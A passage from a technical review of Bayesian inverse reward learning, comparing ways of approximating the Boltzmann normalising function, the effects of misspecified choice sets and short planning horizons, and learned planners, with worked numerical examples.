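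The error grows with the number of demonstrations. Each tilt s contributes −4βs to the log-odds of "strict", which is never positive. A strict person's average tilt is about 1/(5β), so the average contribution is −0.8 however large β is, whereas with the exact normalising function it approaches +0.8 as β grows. After ten demonstrations by a strict person, the odds are typically about 3,000 to 1 against "strict". This does no harm while the robot only has to hold a cup, since both strict and lenient people want it level, but it matters once the robot has to trade tilt against speed.

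A reward function with all its weights at zero rates every trajectory equally, so the max approximation gives it the top score of 1 for any demonstration. If the length of θ is free, the approximation therefore understates how strongly people care, while leaving out Z(θ) exaggerates it. The comparison rule of Palan and colleagues, which also pushes weights towards zero, is the max approximation with two options. Fixing the length of θ prevents this understatement, but some directions of θ may still be broader than others.

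Proposition 4 states that as β goes to infinity, the max approximation is at least as accurate as averaging over N randomly sampled trajectories. The argument is that a finite sample will sometimes miss the best trajectory, which dominates Z(θ) when β is large. Hoegerman and Losey tested both methods on the original cup problem, with ten samples per run and 100 runs, and found that sampling was more accurate at β = 0.5 and the max approximation at β = 5. They say the crossover point depends on the problem.

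As a general statement, Proposition 4 has the same gap as Proposition 3. For a level cup in the strict-or-relaxed problem, using a fixed random sample of angles pushes the belief in "strict" towards 100% as β grows. That limit is 17 percentage points too high, while the max approximation gives a belief that is 33 points too low.

Even where the limit holds, designers can't make use of it, because β describes the person. If someone really behaves like β = 0.5 in the original cup problem, setting β = 5 in the software multiplies the average evidence by ten, from −0.32 to −3.2 units. The learner then reaches the wrong answer sooner. (Exact inference with β wrongly set to 5 also fails for this person, at −1.6 units per demonstration, but there the model is at fault and not the arithmetic.)

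Hoegerman and Losey also simulated people teaching a robot arm. They used β = 5 for noisy people and β = 25 for consistent ones, because below 5 the simulated people acted almost at random. These values depend on the scale of the reward, so they are not directly comparable with the β values for the cup. In a box-pushing task with the noisy people, the max approximation had significantly more error than a method that cancels Z(θ) by simulation. Each simulated person gave only three demonstrations, so a bias that grows with the number of demonstrations had little chance to build up.

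### How the curvature term got lost

In robotics, the approximation was first used on a problem where dropping the curvature is legitimate. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, studied robots that predict what a person steering them is trying to do and then help. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (2014), they credit the 2012 paper with the derivation and explain that if the cost of a trajectory is quadratic, its Hessian is constant, so the integral equals a constant times exp(−cost) of the best trajectory.

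Their hypotheses are goals, such as which of two objects a hand is reaching for. In their main example, the cost is the sum of squared velocities, whichever object is the goal. The curvature is therefore the same for every goal, so the constant cancels, which makes the max approximation exact. If the cost also includes obstacles, as in another of their examples, the approach to one goal may be narrower than the approach to the other, and then the constant may not cancel.

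The argument does not carry over to reward weights. When the reward is θ · Φ(ξ), its Hessian is the sum of the features' Hessians, weighted by θ. If every feature is quadratic, the Hessian is constant across trajectories, but it still changes with θ.

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless uses the approximation for reward weights. It cites *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) for Laplace's method, but divides only by the exponential of the maximum. The robots learn from a series of pushes a person gives them during a task. For each candidate θ, a computer searches beforehand for the best series of pushes a person could have made, trying random timings and optimising the forces.

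In a test with nine people correcting two robot arms that carried a grocery bag, the method identified the right one of three candidates 82% of the time. Treating each push separately scored 31%, about the same as guessing, and using only the final trajectory scored 53%. The three methods also differ in how they model the person, so these results do not show that the curvature term is unimportant. Li and colleagues write the two baselines' likelihoods only with a "∝", so differences in normalisation may also account for part of the gap.

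The bias is probably mild for corrections. Models of corrections, unlike those of full demonstrations, usually include a penalty for the person's effort, which adds the same curvature under every θ. Suppose two reward functions have curvatures of 5 and 1 in some direction. Without a penalty, dropping the determinant lowers the steeper one's log-likelihood by 0.80 relative to the other. If the penalty adds 20 to both curvatures, the difference falls to 0.09.

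*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) also invokes Laplace's method, but expands around the robot's current trajectory ξ_r, which is the best one under the robot's current estimate of θ, not under the candidate being scored. The slope at ξ_r is generally not zero, so a full expansion would contain a slope term as well as a determinant, but the paper's likelihood contains neither. It depends on θ only through exp(θ · [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]), where ξ_h is the trajectory implied by the person's push.

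The logarithm of this expression is linear in θ, so it favours ever larger weights. Leaving out Z(θ) has the same effect, but replacing it with Z_max does not. A bell-curve prior keeps the estimate finite, and its width determines how far each push moves the weights. This rule can work well for adjusting a robot during a task, because people stop pushing once the robot moves as they want. In simulations, Losey and colleagues found a negligible difference in performance between their rule and a more complete offline solution. But good performance on the task does not make the likelihood suitable for measuring uncertainty about θ.

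Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, keep the full Laplace formula for one unknown and drop part of it for another. Their robot estimates β from how much effort a push took, compared with the least effort that would have had the same effect on the features:

β̂ = k / (2λ × excess effort)

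where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on effort. The k comes from the factor (2π/β)^(k/2), which does not cancel when β is the unknown. Without that factor, the likelihood would be exp(−βλ × excess effort), which is highest at β = 0, and the robot would conclude that everyone pushes at random. When Bobu and colleagues turn to estimating θ from the same pushes, they expand around the robot's current trajectory and leave out the determinant.

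Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, keep it. They expand around the demonstration itself, so they do not have to find the best trajectory at all. With g for the slope of the reward at the demonstration, H for its Hessian there and β set to 1, their log-likelihood is

½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) − (d/2) log 2π

The first term penalises reward functions under which a small change would have improved the demonstration. The second favours reward functions with steep peaks, which restores the likelihood that narrow objectives lose under Z_max. The extra computation need not be prohibitive. Levine and Koltun treat the robot's dynamics as linear around the demonstration, which lets them compute the whole expression in time proportional to the length of the trajectory.

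Citations do not reliably distinguish the two versions. Hoegerman and Losey list Levine and Koltun's algorithm among those that use the maximum, although its likelihood includes the determinant. *Diversity in Action* (2020), which infers the objectives of several interacting agents, uses the version with curvature and attributes it to both Levine and Koltun and Dragan and Srinivasa. A reviewer who reads that a paper uses "Laplace's method" therefore has to check whether its likelihood contains a determinant.

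Keeping the determinant has its own difficulties. Its logarithm is undefined if the demonstration lies in a valley of the reward function instead of on a peak. Levine and Koltun get around this by adding an artificial feature that makes every demonstration look like a peak, then gradually reducing the feature's weight to zero. Their formula also omits trajectories far from the demonstration. They present this as an advantage, since a skilled driver may take every turn perfectly on a poor route. But if the driver considered other routes, the choice of route is evidence of the driver's values that the formula leaves out.

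## Estimating the normalising function from sampled alternatives

A machine can also estimate Z(θ) from a random sample of the alternatives. It draws N trajectories uniformly from everything the person could have done and averages their exponentiated rewards:

Ẑ(θ) = (1/N) Σ exp(β R(ξᵢ, θ))

As Hoegerman and Losey note, this average converges to Z(θ) divided by the volume of the trajectory space. That volume is a constant and cancels, as do offsets such as the "+1" in the cup problem. Unlike the max approximation, the average counts the nearly optimal trajectories as well as the best one. It is also unbiased, meaning that Ẑ(θ) is right on average over many repeated draws, even with N = 1.

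But Bayes' rule divides by Z(θ), and adding up evidence requires log Z(θ). An unbiased estimate of Z(θ) gives biased estimates of both.

### Why log Z comes out too low

Suppose the true value is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The estimate is right on average, but its logarithm averages −0.14 instead of 0, and its reciprocal averages 1.33 instead of 1. An underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which *Forward χ² Divergence Based Variational Importance Sampling* (2023) uses to show that the log of a sampled average is biased downwards.

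*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) derives the size of the shortfall by expanding the logarithm around the true value:

average of log Ẑ ≈ log Z − v/(2N)

Here v is the relative variance, which is the variance of exp(β × reward) over random trajectories divided by the square of its mean. The paper calls this bias "completely negligible in practice", because the random error of a single estimate is about √(v/N), which is much larger when N is large. That is reasonable for astronomers who need one estimate per signal. A machine that infers values from K demonstrations adds up K estimates. Even if it draws a fresh sample for each one, the total shortfall from this bias exceeds the total random error after about 4N/v demonstrations.

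The relative variance is large for narrow objectives. If a fraction f of all trajectories are equally good and the rest are worthless, v = 1/f − 1. When f is small, most samples contain too few good trajectories and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional sample gives one that is far too high. Underestimating Z(θ) inflates the likelihood, so the bias favours narrow objectives, unlike the max approximation, which favours broad ones.

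In the cup problem at β = 1, v is 2.93 for "horizontal" and 0.20 for "vertical". With ten uniformly sampled angles, the formula gives a shortfall in log Z of 0.15 for "horizontal" and 0.01 for "vertical". The formula keeps only the leading term, and the full average shortfall for "horizontal" is 0.18. Each demonstration therefore adds about 0.17 too much to the log-odds of "horizontal". The average of 1/Ẑ is 59% too high for "horizontal" and 2% too high for "vertical".

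This does little harm, since a person who wants the cup vertical supplies 2.95 units per demonstration in the other direction. The bias matters more when the hypotheses are harder to tell apart, as with the strict and relaxed people who both want the cup level. The table shows what happens when a relaxed person demonstrates and the machine uses ten sampled angles:

| β | Average shortfall in log Z: strict | Relaxed | Average log-odds of "strict" per demonstration: exact | With ten samples |
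|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.01 | −0.97 | −0.80 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.18 | −2.38 | −0.55 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.53 | −2.39 | +2.1 |

At β = 10, more data makes the machine more certain that a relaxed person is strict. If the length of θ is not fixed, sampling too few alternatives therefore makes the machine overestimate how strongly people care.

At β = 5, the formula predicts a shortfall of 0.93 for "strict", less than half the actual shortfall. When the sample is too small to include angles near the peak, the estimate depends almost entirely on the best angle sampled, and the shortfall grows in proportion to β. When N is large compared with v, doubling N halves the shortfall, so rerunning the inference with twice the sample is an easy test.

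Long trajectories make this much worse. If the reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each number that describes the trajectory, the terms' factors (1 + v) multiply. Seven joints at ten moments give 70 numbers. If each term is as undemanding as "vertical", v for the whole trajectory is about 300,000, and reducing the shortfall to 0.1 takes 1.5 million samples. If each term is as demanding as "horizontal", v is about 4 × 10⁴¹.

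### Better samples and corrected logarithms

Importance sampling reduces v by drawing trajectories from a proposal, a distribution that favours trajectories likely to contribute large terms, and dividing each term by the proposal's density. *Forward χ² Divergence Based Variational Importance Sampling* relates the bias to the number of samples and to a measure of how far the proposal is from the ideal one. For Z(θ), the ideal proposal is the Boltzmann distribution, which would give an exact answer from one sample. It can't be used because its density contains Z(θ), but a planner can find trajectories near the best one under each θ. A proposal that mixes draws from this neighbourhood with uniform draws covers the peak and still samples other trajectories.

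Other methods correct the logarithm afterwards. Nowozin (2018), in *Debiasing Evidence Approximations*, shows that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N and applies the jackknife, a standard statistical correction. In its simplest form, the machine recomputes log Ẑ with each sample left out in turn, averages the results, and reports

N × log Ẑ (all samples) − (N − 1) × average of log Ẑ (one left out)

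This cancels the 1/N term but generally increases the variance. It also assumes that the 1/N term accounts for most of the bias, which is false for "strict" at β = 5 with ten samples. A Russian roulette estimator, which *Neural Empirical Bayes* (2020) uses for a similar quantity, adds a random number of correction terms so that the estimate is correct on average.

None of these corrections helps if the machine draws one sample and reuses it. In the strict-or-relaxed problem at β = 1, a sample of ten angles shifts the log-odds by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.43, in addition to the bias. Over 40 demonstrations, these random errors add up to a standard deviation of 2.7 if the machine draws a fresh sample each time, and 17 if it reuses the same one.

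Using the same sample for both hypotheses reduces the error here. A sample that happens to raise one estimate also raises the other, so part of the error cancels in the ratio. With separate samples, the standard deviation would be 0.56. Where compute allows, a designer should therefore share samples across candidate reward functions but redraw them for each demonstration.

### Inverse reward design

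Redrawing is expensive when every alternative requires a planning run, as it does in inverse reward design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from an engineer who has written weights θ̃ and tested them in a training environment. Let φ(θ̃) be the average features of the robot's behaviour when it plans with θ̃ in that environment. They assume that the engineer is more likely to write θ̃ if the resulting behaviour scores well under the weights θ that the engineer really has in mind. The posterior is then

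P(θ | θ̃) ∝ exp(β θ · φ(θ̃)) P(θ) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β θ · φ(θ′)) dθ′

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate this integral over possible written weights in two ways. The sampled normaliser draws a finite set of alternative weights, plans with each one, and adds up exp(β θ · φᵢ) over the resulting behaviours. The maximum-entropy normaliser replaces the integral over reward functions with one over trajectories:

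Z(θ) = (∫ exp(θ · Φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This treats the engineer as if they had given β demonstrations with features φ(θ̃). In a small gridworld, dynamic programming can then compute the normalising function without sampling. But the engineer was choosing between reward functions, not trajectories, so the method replaces a sampling error with a modelling error.

For the sampled version, they found that it helped to add a term to the sum for the behaviour that is optimal under the candidate θ. (The printed formula adds θ · φ(θ) without the exponential, which is probably a misprint, since a raw reward can be negative and is not on the same scale as the other terms.) They give no figures or explanation, but the analysis above suggests a reason. A random sample underestimates Z(θ) mainly because it misses the best behaviour under θ. The extra term guarantees that the sum includes this behaviour, so no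 candidate can get a score above one for a behaviour that is far from its best.

The extra term also has a cost, because it is not a random draw and gets the same weight as the others. Replacing one of the ten random angles in the cup problem with the candidate's own best angle has the following effect on the log-odds of "horizontal":

| β | Average bias per demonstration: ten random angles | Nine random angles and the candidate's best |
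|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.17 | −0.39 |
| 5 | +1.8 | −1.1 |
| As β grows | Increases without limit | Approaches −1.61 |

The bias is now towards the broad objective, and in the limit it equals the bias of the max approximation. At β = 1 the extra term does more harm than good. It helps when the sample would otherwise miss the peak, which is likely when there are many features.

### What Lavaland tests

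Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both normalisers in a gridworld called Lavaland. The engineer wants the robot to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava, but the training map contains only dirt (70%) and grass (30%) around the target. The test map is 5% lava. The robot samples reward functions from its posterior and plans for the worst of them, and the experimenters count the runs in which it touches lava.

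In the simplest version, the robot can recognise lava, but nothing in training shows what the engineer thinks of it. In another version, the robot has two sensors that agree in training but disagree in the test, where lava looks like grass to one and like the target to the other. In both versions, robots that treated the written reward as evidence avoided the lava more often than robots that obeyed it literally.

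These results support keeping a posterior, but they are a weak test of the normaliser. No trajectory on the training map touches lava, so the lava weight affects neither exp(β θ · φ(θ̃)) nor Z(θ). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight equals its prior whichever normaliser the robot uses, even Z(θ) = 1. The same is true of the two-sensor version, because the training data don't show how to divide a weight between two sensors that always agree.

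In the harder versions, the terrain type is visible only through 50 noisy features, so the lava weight is no longer separate from the others and the normaliser can matter. When the engineer's reward was a linear function of the raw features, the results were similar to those in the simple versions. When the reward relied on a classifier trained to recognise dirt, grass and target, all the methods did much worse.

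In a preliminary comparison, the robot was substantially more robust when it picked the worst reward function separately at each step than when it picked one for the whole trajectory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that approximate inference is the reason. The step-by-step rule works if each bad terrain is penalised by at least one posterior sample, whereas the whole-trajectory rule needs a single sample that penalises them all. Extreme caution can therefore hide a poor posterior. It also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things as well as unfamiliar bad ones.

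*Active Inverse Reward Design* makes the sum short enough to compute in full. The engineer picks from a small set of reward functions selected by the machine, and Z(θ) has one term for each. The machine plans for every available option beforehand and reuses the stored trajectories for all candidates. In simulations, as few as five questions with randomly chosen small sets led to better behaviour in new environments than one choice from the full set. The paper attributes this to what the engineer reveals about second-best behaviours. More accurate normalisation can't explain the improvement, because the full set in this experiment was also small enough for exact computation.

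### Simulating until the answer matches

A program that can simulate the modelled person can estimate the likelihood p of an observed choice as the share of simulations that reproduce it, without estimating Z(θ). Van Opheusden and colleagues use this approach in both biased and unbiased estimators, and explain where the bias comes from and how to remove it.

Let p be the probability that a simulation matches. If m of a fixed number of simulations, M, match, the obvious estimate of log p is log(m/M). This is minus infinity when nothing matches, so van Opheusden and colleagues use log((m + 1)/(M + 1)). That estimate is still biased, as is every other estimate based on a fixed M. The average of any such estimate is a sum over the possible values of m, weighted by their binomial probabilities, so it is a polynomial in p. Since log p is not a polynomial, the two cannot be equal for every p.

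They compare this with a gambler who has lost 100 bets on a slot machine. The chance of winning could be 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, which hardly affects whether to keep playing but changes the logarithm of that chance by several units. In a fitted model, a single observation with p below 1/(2M) can bias the log-likelihood by one unit or more.

Inverse binomial sampling, the unbiased estimator, stops at the first match. If this happens on attempt K, the estimate of log p is

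−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1))

or zero if the first attempt matches. To see why it is unbiased, note that the term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k attempts all fail, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The average of the estimate is therefore −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ/k, and this is the power series for log p. The variance never exceeds π²/6, however small p is.

The method needs an average of 1/p simulations per observation. Suppose a robot sorts cup angles into bins of 10 degrees and sees a cup in the lowest bin. At β = 1, it needs about 2 simulations on average under "horizontal" and 20 under "vertical". Most of the simulations are thus for hypotheses that explain the data badly, which are the ones that a fixed sample gets wrong. If the model cannot reproduce the observation at all, the loop never ends, so van Opheusden and colleagues stop it at a threshold.

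They compared the two estimators on three tasks by simulating people with known parameters and trying to recover them:

- In a task about judging which way a pattern tilts (600 trials), fixed sampling gave a strongly biased estimate of perceptual noise with fewer than 20 simulations per trial. It could not estimate the lapse rate, the share of trials on which the person guesses, accurately even with 100. Inverse binomial sampling estimated the noise well with an average of 2.2.
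- In a task about spotting which of six patterns had changed (400 trials), fixed sampling underestimated the noise with fewer than 50 simulations and the lapse rate even with 100. Inverse binomial sampling had little bias and came close to the precision of the exact likelihood.
- In a board game similar to tic-tac-toe (100 moves), no exact likelihood exists, because the simulated player searches a random tree of future moves. Fixed sampling underestimated the noise in the player's judgements even with 100 simulations, while inverse binomial sampling estimated it accurately with a quarter as many. For the rate at which the player overlooks features of the board, both methods were biased and had similar errors.

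The noise is underestimated because a fixed sample almost never gives a log-likelihood below log(1/(M + 1)). The model is therefore penalised too little for surprising choices and can account for them with less noise. In value inference, the corresponding mistake would be to set β too high and treat a person's slips as stronger evidence of their values than they are.

Inverse binomial sampling suits models in which people choose from a short list of moves but the probability of each choice has no formula. It can't handle whole robot trajectories, because a simulation will practically never reproduce the observed trajectory out of 10⁷⁰ possibilities. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest accepting near matches for continuous data. However, a loose tolerance changes the likelihood, and the number of simulations needed grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks.

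### Sampling from the wrong set of options

So far, the machine has had the correct set of alternatives, and the only difficulty has been sampling enough of them to cover the set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the set itself is wrong. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheap pack infers that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

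They sort such mistakes into five classes. The letter is A if the best option is in both the person's real set and the robot's assumed set, and B if only the robot's set contains it. The number is 1 if the robot's set is a subset of the person's, 2 if it is a superset, and 3 if the two merely overlap. (B1 is impossible, since a subset cannot contain an option that the full set lacks.) In four gridworlds with lava and a goal, they drew random pairs of sets for each class and had a simulated person demonstrate the best available path. Regret is the reward the robot loses compared with a robot that infers from the correct set:

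| Class | Best option is in | Robot's set compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Both sets | Smaller | 0.04 |
| A2 | Both sets | Larger | −0.04 |
| A3 | Both sets | Overlapping | −0.001 |
| B2 | Robot's set only | Larger | 0.228 |
| B3 | Robot's set only | Overlapping | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The high mean for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. These cases can happen when the person's demonstration is the worst option in the robot's set, and the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants.

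The posterior was also too concentrated in A1, where its entropy was 0.256 too low, and too spread out in A2, where its entropy was 0.256 too high. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if every pair of sets is as likely as the same pair with the roles swapped, and if the person would give the same demonstration from either set. Under these conditions, swapping the sets reverses the sign of the regret, so the positive and negative values cancel.

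A machine that samples alternatives to save computation always considers fewer of them than the person does. The reverse case, in which the machine considers everything and the person only a random handful, never occurs, so the errors of A1 are not offset on average. The evidence that these errors damage behaviour is weak, since the mean regret of 0.04 comes from 24 runs with a standard deviation of 0.49. The evidence of overconfidence is much stronger, at more than five standard errors.

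Class A1 is also a favourable case, because the robot's set still contains the best option. Freedman and colleagues leave out cases where the person picks something outside the robot's set, reasoning that the robot would detect an impossible choice and could fall back on safe behaviour. A program that averages over random trajectories does not detect such a choice, because calculating Ẑ(θ) does not involve checking whether the demonstration is in the sample.

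They advise designers to err on the side of a large set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Their example of a realistic human bias shows that this advice has limits. A person who understands "goal" as the place to stop considers only paths that end there, while the robot also considers a path that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. The person's best path crosses lava, so the robot infers that they are fairly tolerant of it. The regret was 0.666, even though the robot's posterior was less confident than it should have been.

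Drawing more samples doesn't correct this kind of error, because the estimate converges on the normaliser for the wrong set of alternatives. Suppose someone wants the cup vertical but can't turn their wrist beyond 25 degrees, so they hold the cup at 25 degrees. At β = 1, exact inference over the full range of angles gives "horizontal" a probability of 58%. Restricting the range to angles the person can reach gives "vertical" a probability of 82%.

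### Keeping the person's choice in the sample

Economists faced the problem of too many alternatives in the 1970s, when they began to model where people choose to live. Their multinomial logit model is the same as the Boltzmann model, and its normaliser sums over every dwelling on the market. McFadden (1978), in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, showed that a small random sample of dwellings is enough to estimate the model, provided it includes the one the person chose.

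For each observed choice i, the researcher forms a set D from i and some randomly selected alternatives, and then asks how likely the person was to choose i, given that the choice was one of the options in D. With π(D | j) for the probability of drawing the set D if the person had chosen j, Bayes' rule gives

P(i | D, θ) = π(D | i) exp(β R(i, θ)) / Σ π(D | j) exp(β R(j, θ)), summed over the options j in D

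The full Z(θ) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The short sum is therefore the exact normaliser for a narrower question, as in the comparisons between two trajectories, rather than an estimate of Z(θ), and the logarithm causes no bias. McFadden showed that maximising this likelihood gives consistent estimates, which converge on the true parameters as the number of observed choices grows. This holds for a set of any size, even a pair. The only condition on the sampling is that every option in D could have led to the same D if the person had chosen it.

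If the researcher picks the alternatives uniformly at random, π(D | j) is the same for every j and cancels. Other schemes need the correction. For example, if D contains the chosen dwelling and one random dwelling from every other neighbourhood, π(D | j) is proportional to the number of dwellings in j's neighbourhood.

In the cup problem, the robot would include the demonstrated angle in the sum along with the random ones. At β = 1, a level cup then adds an average of 1.08 to the log-odds of "horizontal" with one random alternative and 2.40 with nine. The exact calculation gives 2.95. A small sample now weakens the evidence instead of adding bias. At β = 10, even one random alternative per demonstration identifies relaxed people correctly given enough demonstrations, whereas averaging over ten random angles leads to the wrong answer.

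The guarantee holds only if the Boltzmann model is correct and the sampling scheme does not depend on θ. These conditions are easy to break in robotics. The extra term in inverse reward design breaks the second, because each candidate adds its own optimum to the sum. Adding the behaviour produced by the reward function the engineer wrote instead would satisfy that condition.

Some robots sample alternatives close to the demonstration, which Hoegerman and Losey list as a common approach. Including the demonstration in the set is then not always enough. If the robot makes a single alternative by adding symmetric random noise, π(D | j) is the same for both trajectories and cancels. With several alternatives scattered around the demonstration, the demonstration is usually near the middle of the set, and the same set would have been less likely if another of its trajectories had been the demonstration,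 so the sum needs the π(D | j) weights.

Consistency also concerns only the best-fitting θ, not the whole posterior. In *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives*, Dekker and Bansal (2021) study how much the posterior from sampled sets differs from the full posterior when data are limited. They show that uniform sampling, in which every possible set is equally likely, is sufficient to minimise the expected loss of information about the parameters at any sample size. Under importance sampling, McFadden's correction still gives the right point estimate in large samples, but they find no such guarantee for the posterior in small ones.

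This leaves designers with an awkward choice, because uniformly sampled alternatives are often so poor that rejecting them is weak evidence of the person's values. Dekker and Bansal cite a recommendation to sample at least an eighth of all the options, and a study in which sampling 5% worked well. Neither figure helps with continuous trajectories, because any finite sample is a vanishing fraction of an infinite set.

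## Predicting the person with a cheaper planner

A machine that applies the Boltzmann model one action at a time still needs the Q-values, the long-run values of the actions, and finding them takes a new round of planning for every reward function that MCMC proposes. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that PolicyWalk, the sampler Ramachandran and Amir introduced, took 0.86 seconds per effective sample (the equivalent of one independent draw) on a grid of 9 squares and 246 seconds on a grid of 144. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when planning requires training a neural network, a single round can take hours, and the sampler would need thousands of rounds.

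Researchers economise in four main ways:

- They shorten the planning horizon, either by looking only a few steps ahead or by discounting later rewards heavily.
- They stop the planner early. Value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, computes Q-values in repeated sweeps, each of which carries information about rewards one step further back. If it starts from zero, two sweeps give the same values as looking two steps ahead.
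- They use a neural network that imitates a planner. If the network is differentiable, the machine can adjust the reward function by gradient descent until the predicted behaviour matches the person's.
- They skip planning and estimate the likelihood from examples of behaviour with known reward functions.

### A walk through mud

A demonstration in the cup problem is a single angle, so it requires no planning. Suppose instead that a person follows a path across three muddy squares to a café. Before each step the person can walk on or stop, and stopping ends the walk with a reward of 0. The machine considers two hypotheses with equal prior probability. Under "café", each muddy square is worth −1 and the café is worth 6. Under "mud", each muddy square is worth 1 and the café is worth 0.

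At β = 1 and without discounting, the probability of walking on is 1/(1 + exp(−Q)), where Q is the value of walking on. The person walks all the way to the café. The table shows Q at each decision, first with full planning and then with a planner that looks only two steps ahead:

| Where the person decides | "Café", full planning | "Mud", full planning | "Café", two steps | "Mud", two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
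| Start | 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| First muddy square | 4 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Second muddy square | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Third muddy square | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Probability of the whole walk | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Posterior probability | 75% | 25% | 20% | 80% |

At the first two decisions, the café is beyond the two-step planner's range. Under the "café" hypothesis, the planner therefore assigns walking on a value of −1 (one muddy square, then stopping), and the model predicts a 73% chance that the person will stop at each decision. The person walks on both times, so the machine infers that they probably like mud.

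Observing more walks makes the error worse. With full planning, each walk by a person who wants the café adds an average of 0.96 to the log-odds in favour of the truth. With the two-step planner, each walk subtracts an average of 1.23, and after ten walks the typical odds are about 230,000 to 1 that the person likes mud. A planner that looks three steps ahead, one fewer than the problem requires, still gives "café" a probability of only 46% after one walk. One that plans the whole way with a discount factor of 0.5 gives it 32%.

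### Means mistaken for ends

When the real reward is farther ahead than the machine plans, it can only attribute the person's behaviour to nearer rewards. Suppose it looks only one step ahead but can assign any reward to each square. Given enough observed walks, it will match the person's true odds of walking on by assigning rewards of 3, 4 and 5 to the muddy squares and 6 to the café. These are the Q-values in the first column of the table. A robot that used them as rewards and planned properly would keep the person in the mud to collect 5 points per step.

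In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove a general version for comparisons. Their simulated person compares two single steps from the same state and considers later consequences, while the learner assumes that only immediate reward matters. If the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the person's value function (which includes expected future reward) plus a constant. Comparing trajectories avoids the integral Z(θ) but not this error.

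They also give an example of how harmful the result can be. A person waits in an ordinary state worth 0 and has a small probability ε of leaving it at each step. Leaving takes the person through an unpleasant state worth −1 to a goal worth M, and then back to the start. A robot that optimises the learned reward stays in the unpleasant state forever, which is the worst possible outcome. This happens whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 0.1, M only has to exceed about 1.12, slightly more than the 1 lost in the unpleasant state. With longer trajectories the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value, but when M is large and ε is small, even a small amount of value in the mixture has the same result.

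### When a short horizon is appropriate

The two-step planner is wrong about the café only because the person plans further ahead than that. For someone who looks two steps ahead, it gives the correct likelihood, and using a full planner would be a mistake. The horizon is part of the model of the person, so limited computing power is a poor reason for choosing it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) treats the discount factor as part of that model, and studies experts who share a reward function but differ in how far ahead they plan.

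A more realistic model of how people plan sometimes also takes less computation. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) argues that people make partial plans and revise them as they go, so an observer need not compute the optimal plan for every possible goal. Its algorithm extends the hypothetical person's partial plans as it observes new actions, and can infer goals even from failed attempts. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together, but notes that a few actions often fit more than one set of preferences.

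Short horizons can also help statistically. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) report that when data are limited, a horizon shorter than the true one often gives better results in less time. They explain that the horizon controls how complex the predicted policies can be, so a shorter one reduces overfitting. In a Bayesian calculation, however, the prior and the averaging over hypotheses already limit overfitting, and the bias from a short horizon remains when demonstrations become plentiful. Xu and colleagues suggest learning the horizon together with the reward.

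### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) asked whether a machine could learn how a person plans. This is impossible without further assumptions, because any reward function can explain any behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. They therefore gave the machine either some tasks with known rewards or a starting point close to optimal planning.

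The tasks were 14 × 14 gridworlds in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Shah and colleagues simulated an optimal demonstrator and five biased ones: two that overvalued immediate rewards, one that noticed only nearby rewards, and one overconfident and one underconfident about where its moves would take it. Each also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann rule. The learned planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate ten sweeps of value iteration. They scored each inferred reward function by planning optimally with it and measuring the reward earned as a percentage of the maximum.

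For the optimal demonstrator, inference with an exact planner scored 98.1%, and the two versions with a learned planner scored 86.9% and 86.2%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from moving to a differentiable planner dwarfs the gain from learning a person's biases. The detailed results in their appendix support a narrower conclusion. Averaged over the six demonstrators of each kind, the scores are:

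| Planner used for inference | Noise-free demonstrators | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 96% | 48% |
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann behaviour | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network trained jointly with the rewards | 87% | 86% |

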